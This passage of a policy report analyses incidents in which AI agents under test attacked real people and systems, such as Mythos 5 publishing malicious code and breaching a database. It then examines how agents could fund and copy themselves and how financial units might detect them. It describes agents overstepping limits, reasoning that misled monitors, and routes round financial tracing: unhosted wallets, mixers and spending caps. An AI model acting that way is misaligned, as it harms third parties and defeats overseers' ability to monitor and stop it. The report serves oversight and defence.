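According to AISI, the agent was still trying to complete its task when it targeted real people. AISI's staff had made this possible by leaving internet access open and the filters off, and by having no system for reviewing an agent's actions before it carried them out. They had also not told the agents that deceiving people or attacking outside systems was forbidden, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

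Some of the prompts for the harder range also mistakenly declared the intended way in to be out of bounds, so an agent that accepted the prompt had no legitimate way to succeed. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, and AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. The mistake does not fully explain the incident, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

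Memory may also have contributed. Pignati says AISI's technical report notes that condensing the record of a long run can turn a suspicion into a false certainty. An agent might first reason that a developer could be a real person, then a few summaries later read in its own summary only that the developer is part of the exercise. Operators who rely on an agent to remember a limit over several days should probably restate it outside the summary.

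AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing. The institute said it would add finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action before it happens, and checks that agents can complete each task by the intended route. It also began searching old records for similar behaviour it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by its August report. AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

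These changes are sensible, but an outside security engineer might ask why some of them were not already in place. AISI partly concedes the point, saying that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It was unusually well placed to notice the improvement, because its job is to track it.

AISI also arranged for METR to review the incident independently and has been sharing its transcripts. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet, so all the detailed accounts come from AISI, which ran the test, and the company that made the model.

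### Permissive tests or a general tendency

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it surprising that AISI had run the agents without any network restrictions, but "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets. On this reading, if an evaluator asks a model to hack, removes its filters and connects it to the internet, the result is better evidence about the evaluator than about the model. Anthropic makes a milder version of this argument about its own incidents. It thinks they are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

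Every agent in the AISI and ExploitGym cases was doing offensive work on instruction, so attacking a real target instead of a simulated one was a smaller departure from its task than a break-in would be for an agent assigned to bookkeeping. Better isolation would have protected the developers whatever the model did. ROME is a partial exception, since its prompts required neither mining nor an outside connection, but it too was a model in training and not a finished product.

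The permissive set-up explains how the agents could reach real people. It explains less well why most of the models in AISI's test did not target any, or why Mythos 5 continued despite good evidence that its targets were real. In the worst run, the agent carried on after reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real".

AISI investigated this in a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the record of the worst run at the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code, and condensed it into the kind of summary the agent would normally read. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. From each edited summary, they either let Mythos 5 continue, with another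 program simulating the outside world, or asked it directly whether an attack would be within the rules.

The two methods gave very different results. When questioned, Mythos 5 usually answered after about four edits that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it was left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A government that assessed this model by asking it questions would have judged it much too favourably.

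The model's written reasoning was not much more reliable. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, for reasons that did not support this. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Such reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed a similar incident of its own, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

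Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in AISI's replay frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would cause real harm. This is weaker evidence of a general tendency than it seems, because the replay began from a summary of Mythos 5's own work, with the plan made and the attack nearly ready. The other models were therefore deciding whether to continue something they had not started. Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript and measured how often a model initiated the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 did so in 83 per cent of runs, and three other models in between 0 and 13 per cent. The difference in starting points may explain much of the gap between the two studies. If so, models are more willing to continue an attack than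 to begin one, which is worrying in a system where agents hand work to each other.

AISI also built 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and an unrelated possible target, and ran eight recent models on them. Other models made the same kind of unsanctioned attack as Mythos 5 in a range of them. So the behaviour does not depend on one unlucky sequence of events, though all the scenarios were hacking exercises.

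Newer models seem to do better. When Anthropic recreated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30 per cent of the time. In AISI's replay, Opus 5.5 did not attack at all, but AISI's researchers think this may be partly because it more often reasons that it may be in a test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation so often that they could not trust the results. The apparent improvement could therefore reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

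On balance, the evidence supports a tendency for agents to exceed their instructions, but a narrower one than some headlines implied. In the test incidents, the agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given and did not stop at limits that a person would have understood. Security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. None of the agents is known to have pursued a long-term aim of its own. The tendency varies considerably between models, which suggests that training can reduce it. For now, isolation is a more dependable protection than training, although researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

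### Which incidents become known

Most of what governments know about these events comes from the companies responsible for the agents. Those companies decide which records to search, what counts as an incident and when to publish.

Anthropic's disclosures are among the most detailed, but its first report was incomplete. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, and nobody at the company had known about it in the roughly seven months since. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a simple filter cut the total to 9.2 million, and one of Anthropic's own models read those.

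The company also changed its diagnosis. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its behaviour reckless, and said it should have relied less on the model's stated beliefs. A regulator acting on the July account would have told companies to check their network settings but not to change their models.

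The harm in that case was more concrete than at AISI. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and it used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Earlier in the run, it had looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account, and had tried to use other people's credentials for payment services. It stopped trying to pay when it found a free email provider. This failed attempt may be more useful than the attack for studying whether agents could finance themselves, and it is public only because Anthropic chose to release the transcript.

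Outside investigators only partly solve the problem. OpenAI invited METR in, gave it more than a thousand complete transcripts and extended the visit twice. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that it made no important redactions beyond those they flag. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments. They also acknowledge that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their conclusions, but a public investigator with legal powers would not have needed an invitation.

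The bias can run in either direction. A company that searches carefully and publishes everything will look worse than one that does neither, so ranking companies by disclosed incidents could penalize the wrong ones. According to Out-Law, some commentators questioned whether the July disclosures were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. Disclosing incidents seems an odd way to advertise, but a company does have some interest in choosing incidents that make its models look powerful and its response competent.

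Reported incidents are also biased towards tests, because evaluators keep full transcripts and have a reason to read them, while a business that uses an agent to handle invoices may keep only a list of completed payments. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but the absence of reports would be more convincing if anyone examined ordinary use as closely.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. This access would make the account of any one incident much more trustworthy, but it would not help with incidents that the company failed to find or did not invite investigators to examine.

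## How an AI agent could earn, hold and spend money

The agents in these incidents ran on computers that their operators paid for. An agent cut off from its operator would have to steal computing power or earn the money to buy it. Trials in 2026 suggest that agents can already hold and spend money fairly easily but struggle to earn enough of it.

### Models of self-sustaining agents

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a threat model that Google DeepMind and other researchers proposed in 2023. In this model, an AI system earns revenue, buys resources, copies and improves itself, and then earns more with the additional copies. The cycle works only if each copy earns more than it costs.

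Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write this condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs are for running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. The last of these can be large. An agent that completes one paid job in four has to cover the cost of four attempts with one fee.

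An agent that breaks even can still be easy to stop, because the company hosting it can switch it off however much money it has. Qu and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the agent starts new copies faster than others take them down. They think such agents could appear soon, though they accept there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. In their view, an agent would not need general business skill, since one narrow trade that was sometimes profitable might be enough.

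Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of AI agents that take computing power by hacking instead of buying it. In each round, a fraction μ of the agents is lost because defenders find them, someone shuts them down or their computing budget runs out. A successful round adds κ new agents for each existing one. The population grows if the chance of success is above μ/κ. For example, if a tenth of the agents are lost each round and a success adds one new agent for every two existing ones, the chance of success has to be above 20 per cent.

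If the agents work alone, the population's size does not affect whether it grows. If they cooperate, a larger group may succeed more often. For example, a group of 50 with a 10 per cent chance of success would shrink, while a group of 5,000 with a 30 per cent chance would grow, even though no individual agent was more capable. A test on a handful of agents would not reveal this effect. But the model also assumes that computing power never becomes scarce and that a larger population is no easier to detect, and both assumptions favour growth. Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a framework for discussion, not a forecast.

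*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) presents software that pays for its own servers. Each server costs €98 a month, shares openly licensed videos, holds bitcoin and follows fixed rules without using a language model. Every 12 hours it checks whether to renew its lease or pay for another server. When its lease has nearly run out, it sends its remaining money to the richest server it can find.

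In a simulation with €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and the last one expired on day 153. The same money would have kept one server running for about eight and a half years, so copying made the fleet harder to shut down but much shorter-lived. In a second simulation, the researchers set the fleet's income at ten times the rent, partly because about half of the payments failed to arrive. That fleet was still running after 510 days. The results show that software can handle the leases and payments, but not that anyone would pay for the service.

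The second simulation also let each server's caution about spending differ slightly from its parent's. The less cautious servers multiplied about 50 per cent faster while money was coming in, and they did not die off faster when it stopped. If AI agents behaved similarly, a population of them might come to copy themselves rapidly even if nobody designed them to.

### Trials with real and simulated businesses

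Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, published the results of its latest trial on 5 December 2026. Three leading models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
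| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses listed for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* ranged from $18 to $503, excluding the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by hardly trading. It read the rule on delivery times so strictly that it turned away paying customers, and Andon Labs concluded that it had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

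Fable's five businesses spent about $2.45 for every dollar they took in, much of it on advertising. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on an advertisement bought something, compared with a typical 4 per cent for businesses run by people. At 4 per cent, with the same spending, the businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and spent about $1,710, nearly breaking even, not counting computing costs.

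The trial may understate what these models could earn over several months, particularly by dishonest means. It lasted only three days, and its rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. An agent outside anyone's control could ignore both rules.

Andon Labs has run a longer trial since April 2026, in which an agent called Luna manages a shop in San Francisco with a starting budget of $100,000. After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 left, according to the German trade site etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the shop was "down $62,000" after four months. One article may contain a mix-up between the money lost and the money left.

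The AI had cost about $20,000, as much as the shop's revenue, so even with free premises, stock and staff, the shop would only have broken even. Luna made some basic mistakes, such as charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It also lost track of its own attendance policy and took months to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026)). An earlier Andon Labs project, a vending machine in Anthropic's office, also lost money at first, partly because staff persuaded the agent to give steep discounts (Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026)).

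Models have done better in some simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, with complications such as hostile suppliers. When three models competed in a version of this test in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it.

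CEO-Bench, a test from Princeton University, was harder. Each model ran a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. Only three models finished with more than that, and a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all the models, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. The test may be harder because mistakes in running a vending machine show up within days, while a software company that neglects its product may not lose customers for months.

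According to etailment, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had made more profit in the company's tests. If so, training models to treat people well also makes them somewhat worse at supporting themselves financially.

### Paid work, trading and theft

An agent could also sell its labour. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 set of real freelance projects, on which one of the best agents then available succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. Models have improved so much since that the figure is probably too low now. They also cite a developer who said that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post.

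Agents can also sell services to other agents, but that market is tiny. In early December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* counted 96,056 services with measured use. Their calls over 30 days were worth $74,931 at list price, an average of 78 cents per service. Actual receipts could be lower, because the index multiplies the number of calls by the advertised price and does not check what anyone paid. Presumably a few services earn far more than the average and most earn almost nothing.

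There is little evidence on whether AI agents can make money by trading. Qu and colleagues list several studies of agents that trade shares and cryptocurrency but give no profit figures. They note that profitable opportunities tend to disappear over time, so an agent that made money one month might not do so the next.

Theft could bring in far more than any of these. In 2025, thieves took $2.87 billion in nearly 150 cryptocurrency hacks, including $1.46 billion from a single exchange, according to TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*. The other hacks averaged about $9.5 million each. These figures cover crime in general, so they show how much weaknesses in financial software can be worth, not how much an agent could steal unaided. But given how well the newest models do on cyber ranges, a forecast that considers only honest income could be badly wrong, because one successful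 theft might cover an agent's costs for centuries if it could spend the money.

### Accounts, companies and wallets

An agent has no legal identity of its own and so cannot legally own anything, as Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy*. Agents have nevertheless controlled money in practice.

In the simplest arrangement, the operator opens an account and gives the agent the card details. Luna, for example, has a debit card on an account that Andon Labs funded. The bank knows who the operator is, and the operator can cancel the card.

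A company can give an agent a more lasting identity. Each business in the December trial had a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments through a platform that Andon Labs runs for autonomous companies. The San Francisco shop belongs to a company that Andon Labs wholly owns, according to News Anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not the agent, formally employs the shop's staff. A company can continue to exist after the person who set it up loses interest, but its bank will still ask who owns it.

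An unhosted wallet avoids these checks, and the currency's own software cannot close it. An agent can create one in seconds. If the agent's operator keeps a copy of the secret key, both can spend the money, so outsiders cannot tell which of them did.

Several companies now sell payment systems made for agents. The exchange Coinbase launched wallets for agents in February 2026, according to the Ukrainian finance site Минфин's *Coinbase запустил криптовалютные кошельки для ИИ-агентов* (2026). The wallets use a payment standard called x402. When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with a price, the agent pays, and the server supplies the service, without a web page or card form. Coinbase said x402 had handled 50 million transactions. At the average price in AgentMarketIndex's figures, about 2.4 cents per call, those transactions would total only about $1.2 million.

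In August, the internet company Cloudflare announced a pair of wallets, one for the owner and one for the agent. The agent can spend only what the owner puts into its wallet. At first customers could only reserve a name, with payments to follow, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝* (2026). In November, Base, a network built on the cryptocurrency system Ethereum, added a way for agents to receive, transfer and spend money (EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base*).

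A spending cap limits how much money an agent can lose through a mistake or a hijacking. It does less to stop an agent from becoming independent. Unless the owner also restricts whom the agent can pay, it could still send money, up to the cap, to an unhosted wallet of its own.

### Agents launched to pay for themselves

Some people have launched agents that are meant to cover their own costs. In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, an agent that starts with a cryptocurrency wallet and has to pay for its own computing. It can build products, launch websites and sell services. The agent stops if its wallet is empty, and it can create a copy of itself and fund the copy's wallet if it makes enough profit, according to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*. The article gives no earnings, so it doesn't show whether the design works.

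Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, criticised the project for putting more distance between people and what AI systems do. According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, he also objected that its supposedly sovereign agents depend on models run by highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This dependence makes the agents easier to cut off.

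Truth Terminal, an earlier example, is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 BBC headline that called it a crypto millionaire. Another project, Spore.fun, lets agents reproduce and compete with one another. Most agents of this kind have relied on issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends largely on jokes or fashion. One popular coin could pay for a great deal of computing, but that would be a lucky windfall rather than a steady income, and an agent launched after the fashion had passed might get nothing.

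### What one copy has to earn

A rough budget shows how much income an agent would need. It assumes that one copy runs all the time, about 730 hours a month, and spends $150 a month on an ordinary server, storage and fees.

| Set-up | Computing per month | Income needed per month | Income needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model through a paid service, $1 an hour | $730 | $880 | $29 |
| Small model on one rented processor, $1.62 an hour | $1,190 | $1,340 | $44 |
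| 27-billion-parameter model on one H100 | $1,830–2,920 | $1,980–3,070 | $65–101 |
| Model of about a terabyte on 16 H100s | $29,200–46,700 | $29,400–46,900 | $970–1,540 |

According to Qu and colleagues, the developer of MiniMax M2.5 reported the $1 rate as the running cost for some uses of that model. The $1.62 is what Amazon's cloud service charged for a machine with one graphics processor in *ReproBAIT* (2026), a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools. The budget assumes that this processor can hold a small model of about 9 billion parameters. The H100 rows use the $2.50 to $4 an hour that Air and colleagues quote. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte needs at least 13, and cloud companies usually rent them in groups of eight.

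On these figures, the largest model needs about 15 times the income of the 27-billion-parameter model. But a group of processors can serve many copies at once. If 20 copies shared the 16 H100s, each would need only about $1,600 to $2,500 a month. A single copy of a large model would therefore struggle to cover its costs where 20 copies might manage. This creates a population threshold for agents that buy their computing power, much like the one Crawley and Tanaka found for agents that steal it.

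Using a closed model means paying its developer. Luna's bill has averaged about $4,000 a month. The cost varies widely between models. On one task in *ReproBAIT*, Claude Opus 5 used about $19 worth of its developer's service per attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol used about $3.

The blog-writing agent's $200 a week would come to about $870 a month, almost enough for the cheapest row, but only if the website kept paying for 2,000 posts a week. Fable's businesses each took in about $1.81 an hour, slightly more than the rent of the small processor, but they spent far more than that to earn it. Fable is also a closed model, much more capable than anything that would fit on that processor. The main difficulty in meeting the budget is probably that the models cheap enough to run are also the least able to earn money.

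An agent could cut its computing bill by three quarters by renting a machine for only six hours a day, if its customers were willing to wait.

An agent needs longer to pay for a second copy than to break even. Under the default rule in the experiment by Dogariu and Pouwelse, an agent must have 90 days of running costs left in reserve after paying for a new copy. An agent running the small model would therefore need about $4,000 for the reserve and $1,340 for the copy's first month. Saving this would take four months if it earned twice its costs, but more than three years if it earned only 10 per cent more than its costs. An agent that only just supports itself is therefore more of a nuisance than the start of a growing population.

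### Where the money meets a firm

Most customers pay by card or bank transfer, so an agent that sells to the public needs an account with a bank or payment company. It must either pass an identity check, which no model managed in AISI's RepliBench tests of April 2025, or use an account that a person has opened. In the December trial, the models were given bank accounts but still had trouble with sign-up forms. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth, but Gemini 4 Neon entered one twice. These obstacles depended partly on the models' honesty, so they would not hold back every agent.

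Customers also have to find the business. All 12 sales in the trial came through Google's advertising, so Google could have prevented them all by closing the advertising accounts.

An agent can avoid banks by trading only in cryptocurrency. Other agents could pay it through x402, and it could keep the money in an unhosted wallet. Qu and colleagues name two services that sell access to models for cryptocurrency, and Dogariu and Pouwelse designed their software for SporeStack, which rents out servers for bitcoin. The agent's money might then never pass through a regulated financial firm, though its customers probably bought their coins from one. But the market for an agent that trades only in cryptocurrency is much smaller. At list prices, everything AgentMarketIndex counts in a month would pay for only about 63 of the small processors in the budget.

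Unless the agent steals computing power, it must buy it from a company. That company can see how much a customer uses and can switch the machines off, but unlike a bank, it usually has no legal duty to verify a customer's identity or report suspicious behaviour. Qu and colleagues argue that this kind of central control can make self-funding agents rarer but cannot prevent them, because an agent can spread its copies across several companies and countries. This is probably right, but making them rarer would still help governments a good deal. An agent that could use only a few lightly supervised sellers would have fewer places to go when one of them closed its account.

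Self-funding systems can have a single point of failure. Every server in Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet regularly downloads new code from one place without checking who wrote it. An investigator who took control of that source could stop the whole fleet with one instruction.

### Whether a person always stands behind the agent

TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, argues that automation does not remove human responsibility and that investigators should ask who controlled the wallet, who configured the agent and who benefited. These questions are easy to answer in nearly all the documented cases. Andon Labs owns its shop, and Wen announced Automaton under his own name. A developer who launches a profitable agent will also usually want a share of the profits. Qu and colleagues expect the first self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay part of their surplus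 into one, and either arrangement creates a record linking the agent to a person.

Some cases fit this view less well. A developer could launch an agent anonymously, as an experiment, and give it the only key to its wallet. The developer would be responsible but might be impossible to find, and could not recall the agent even if willing. In a hijacking, the person who configured the agent is a victim. ROME's mining was uninstructed and had no known beneficiary, so it is unclear who controlled it or who benefited.

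In these cases, finding the person responsible may not stop the agent. Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal status, under which a court could fine an agent or order it to carry insurance. They warn that owners might use this status to avoid liability themselves, and prefer to let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds while anyone who knowingly helped or profited stays liable. Freezing or seizing funds could work for money in a bank, at an exchange or in some stablecoins. It would not work for bitcoin in an unhosted wallet unless the authorities could get the key, and the only copy might be on a rented server they had not found.

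## What financial intelligence units can see

Authorities can't freeze an AI agent's money until someone notices it. In most countries, the financial intelligence unit (FIU) relies mainly on employees at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to report suspicious activity, and does not watch payments as they happen. Many FIUs also receive routine reports of large cash payments or international transfers. The employees are looking for crime, and their tools were not designed to detect software acting on its own.

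### How a payment reaches an FIU

The process starts with customer due diligence, when a firm opens an account. An agent has no legal identity, so the name in the records is its operator's, a company's, or one that the account's real user has borrowed, stolen or invented. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 horizon scan (a survey of risks that may be coming), describes criminals who combined details from stolen documents with their own to make "hybrid" identities, which they used to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. If the firm accepts a false name, that name stays attached to the money through the later steps.

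The firm then monitors the customer's payments. Its software checks each one against fixed rules, such as a limit on transfers from new accounts, and against the customer's history, and sends unusual payments to an employee. In one case FATF describes, a financial institution noticed that a company's payments were unusual in volume, timing and amount, and asked for photographs of its premises. Image analysis showed that the background closely resembled a forgery from an earlier high-risk customer. An AI agent running a business from rented servers would have no premises, so it would have to fake the photographs.

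If the employee still suspects a link to crime, the firm sends the FIU a suspicious transaction report with the names, account numbers, amounts and a written explanation. An agent that earned its money honestly and paid its server bill on time might never give anyone a reason to file one.

Analysts at the FIU compare the report with others. In another of FATF's cases, an FIU combined reports from banks and virtual asset service providers (VASPs) with complaints from the public, and found a fraud that each bank had probably seen only in part. The fraud used a faked news broadcast to promote shares in a fraudulent company. The money went into a central account and then into cryptocurrency through unhosted wallets.

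The FIU can then refer the case to the police or, depending on its powers, have the money frozen. FinCEN, the US unit, reported that its partners froze $182.2 million in fiscal year 2025. Half of this came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to divert a payment. Victims of this fraud have a strong reason to call the bank quickly, but when an AI agent pays for its own servers, there may be no victim to report it.

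The system also depends on firms that rarely file reports. AUSTRAC (2025), the Australian unit, found that in some sectors a few firms file the vast majority of reports, while many others have never filed one. It gave itself until June 2026 to identify the firms that should be reporting more. In July 2026, Australia extended the rules to lawyers, accountants, estate agents and others, adding an estimated 80,000 to 90,000 firms to the 17,000 or so already covered, according to *AUSTRAC Names AI and Crypto as New Laundering Layers* (Chmiel, 2026). AUSTRAC's list of newly regulated businesses does not include companies that rent out servers.

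Speed is a further difficulty. HSF Kramer's *The wash cycle is going digital* (2026) reports that AUSTRAC considers real-time payments particularly problematic because they leave firms less time to detect a payment and intervene. European supervisors made a similar point at a March 2026 seminar, according to Eurofi's summary, *AML challenges raised by AI, crypto and digital technologies*. One said that synthetic identities and automated chains of transactions, running day and night, often delay detection until it is too late to intervene.

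### How investigators follow cryptocurrency

A public blockchain records every transfer but not the names of the people involved. Investigators try to identify which addresses are controlled by the same party, then look for where the money reached a firm that checks its customers' identities.

Suppose an agent has received 0.3 bitcoin at one address and 0.4 at another, and now pays a server company 0.6. The payment has to draw on both addresses, which requires the secret keys to both. A tracing company will therefore assume that the two addresses have the same owner and group them in one cluster. The change, a little under 0.1 bitcoin after fees, usually goes to a new address with the same owner. If the company can identify that address, it adds it to the cluster too. After some months of payments the cluster could contain hundreds of addresses, even though the agent never gave a name.

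The tracers then follow the money out of the cluster until it reaches an address whose owner they know. In *What is The Coin Laundry investigation?*, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists explains how its journalists did this. They collected addresses from scam victims, sanctions lists, complaints and visits to cryptocurrency shops. They then used public blockchain data to find the customer accounts at the exchanges Binance and OKX to which the Cambodian financial group Huione had sent money. Journalists can trace the money only as far as the account, but the police can ask the exchange who owns it.

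For larger studies, the *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) from BlockSec, a blockchain security company, treats all the addresses linked to one type of crime as a single cluster and simulates where the cluster's money went. The simulation leaves out some branches to keep the computing manageable, so it can miss small flows. These omissions have little effect on estimates of a criminal market's size, but they could be a serious problem when tracing an AI agent whose whole budget is a small flow.

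The trail usually weakens in one of these places:

- **Inside an exchange.** The exchange pools its customers' coins, so the ledger does not show which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. Only the exchange's own records do.
- **In a mixer or coinjoin.** Both combine coins from several people. A coinjoin does it in a single transaction, which undermines the assumption that addresses paying together have one owner.
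- **Between blockchains.** When somebody swaps one currency for another, investigators may have to match the two halves by amount and time.

Global Ledger (2026), another tracing company, stops following money once it enters an exchange or mixer. It says that deeper tracing is technically possible but often carries a high risk of error.

An agent that switches to a new wallet has to put money in it, and that transfer is visible. On Ethereum, even a wallet that holds only stablecoins normally needs a little ether for transaction fees, and investigators can sometimes link wallets by finding out who supplied it. Services that hide this link have begun to appear, according to FATF (2026). The bigger obstacle is finding a first address, because without one investigators have no reason to look at any particular wallet. A single address from a server company's invoice may be enough for them to find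 most of an agent's money.

### Signs that might mark an agent

Some of the signs FIUs use to detect deepfake fraud might also apply to an agent. FATF's list includes coordinated activity, quick transfers to newly opened accounts, withdrawals immediately after deposits, unusually high volumes, and several customers using the same device. But many ordinary customers would show these signs too.

| Sign | What an agent might do | Who else does it |
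|---|---|---|
| Timing | Pay at all hours, at regular intervals or seconds after receiving money | Payroll systems, trading programs, shops that move their takings automatically |
| Volume | Make thousands of tiny payments, or far more than the named customer would need to | Games companies, advertising platforms, authorised agents that pay for each request |
| Shared devices | Run several people's accounts from one machine | Families, bookkeepers, firms that use the same cloud company |
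| Synthetic identity documents | Open an account with a forged or partly invented identity | Human fraudsters |

Timing, volume and shared devices mostly indicate automation, which is legal and common. The new payment systems for agents will make it more common. A forged document is much better evidence of wrongdoing, but it does little to show whether the wrongdoer is a person or a program.

An agent could also use a real person's account, opened with that person's real documents. Criminals already do this on a large scale with mules, people who lend their accounts or have them taken over. One supervisor at the Eurofi seminar said 80 per cent of the account numbers in suspicious activity reports belong to mule accounts. An analyst might well mistake an agent's account for another mule account and close it without learning that software was running it.

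The signs will probably become less useful. FATF warns that launderers could train models on normal customers' transactions and use them to imitate payroll or trade payments. AUSTRAC's *Money laundering update 2026* (2026) expects AI to help criminals split up payments so that they look like ordinary customer behaviour. Both are forecasts. An agent that only had to pay for its servers would not need such sophisticated methods. According to HSF Kramer, AUSTRAC has trouble telling terrorism financing from ordinary spending because the sums are small and the payments few. A server bill of $30 to $100 a day, roughly what the cheaper set-ups would need, poses much the same problem.

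### One agent in a million accounts

Even an excellent detector would struggle to find something so rare. Suppose that a million accounts include one run by an uncontrolled agent. A detector catches 99 per cent of such agents and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the other accounts. It will almost certainly flag the agent, but it will also flag about 1,000 innocent accounts (0.1 per cent of 999,999). The chance that a flagged account is the agent's is

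P = (0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.001 × 999,999) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand.

At half an hour each, a thousand alerts would take one analyst 500 hours, or about three months, to review. But the analyst would need some way to recognise the right one, and the detector may already have used everything in the bank's records. The number of false alarms also grows with the number of accounts. Revolut told the Eurofi seminar that it has 70 million customers. With one account each, the same detector would produce about 70,000 false alarms every time Revolut ran it.

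A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is also probably optimistic. A detector that relied on signs of automation would flag far more than one account in a thousand, because many businesses automate their payments. Nobody can measure the detection rate, because bank records contain no confirmed cases of uncontrolled agents on which to test a detector.

A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two such detectors, each with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, would both flag only about one innocent account in a million. In practice, the mistakes of any two detectors would overlap a good deal. An honest shop that moves its takings at three in the morning and makes thousands of small payments could set off both.

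The odds improve much more if investigators start with a lead. If they know that the agent is one of 1,000 accounts that paid a particular server company in a particular week, the same detector would flag the agent and about one innocent account. Finding out which company the agent paid therefore helps more than a large improvement in the detector.

Alerts are also more likely to be correct if uncontrolled agents become common. With 1,000 of them in a million accounts, about half of the detector's alerts would be correct. General screening would therefore start to work well only after the problem had become serious.

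### What FATF and the FIUs have said about agents

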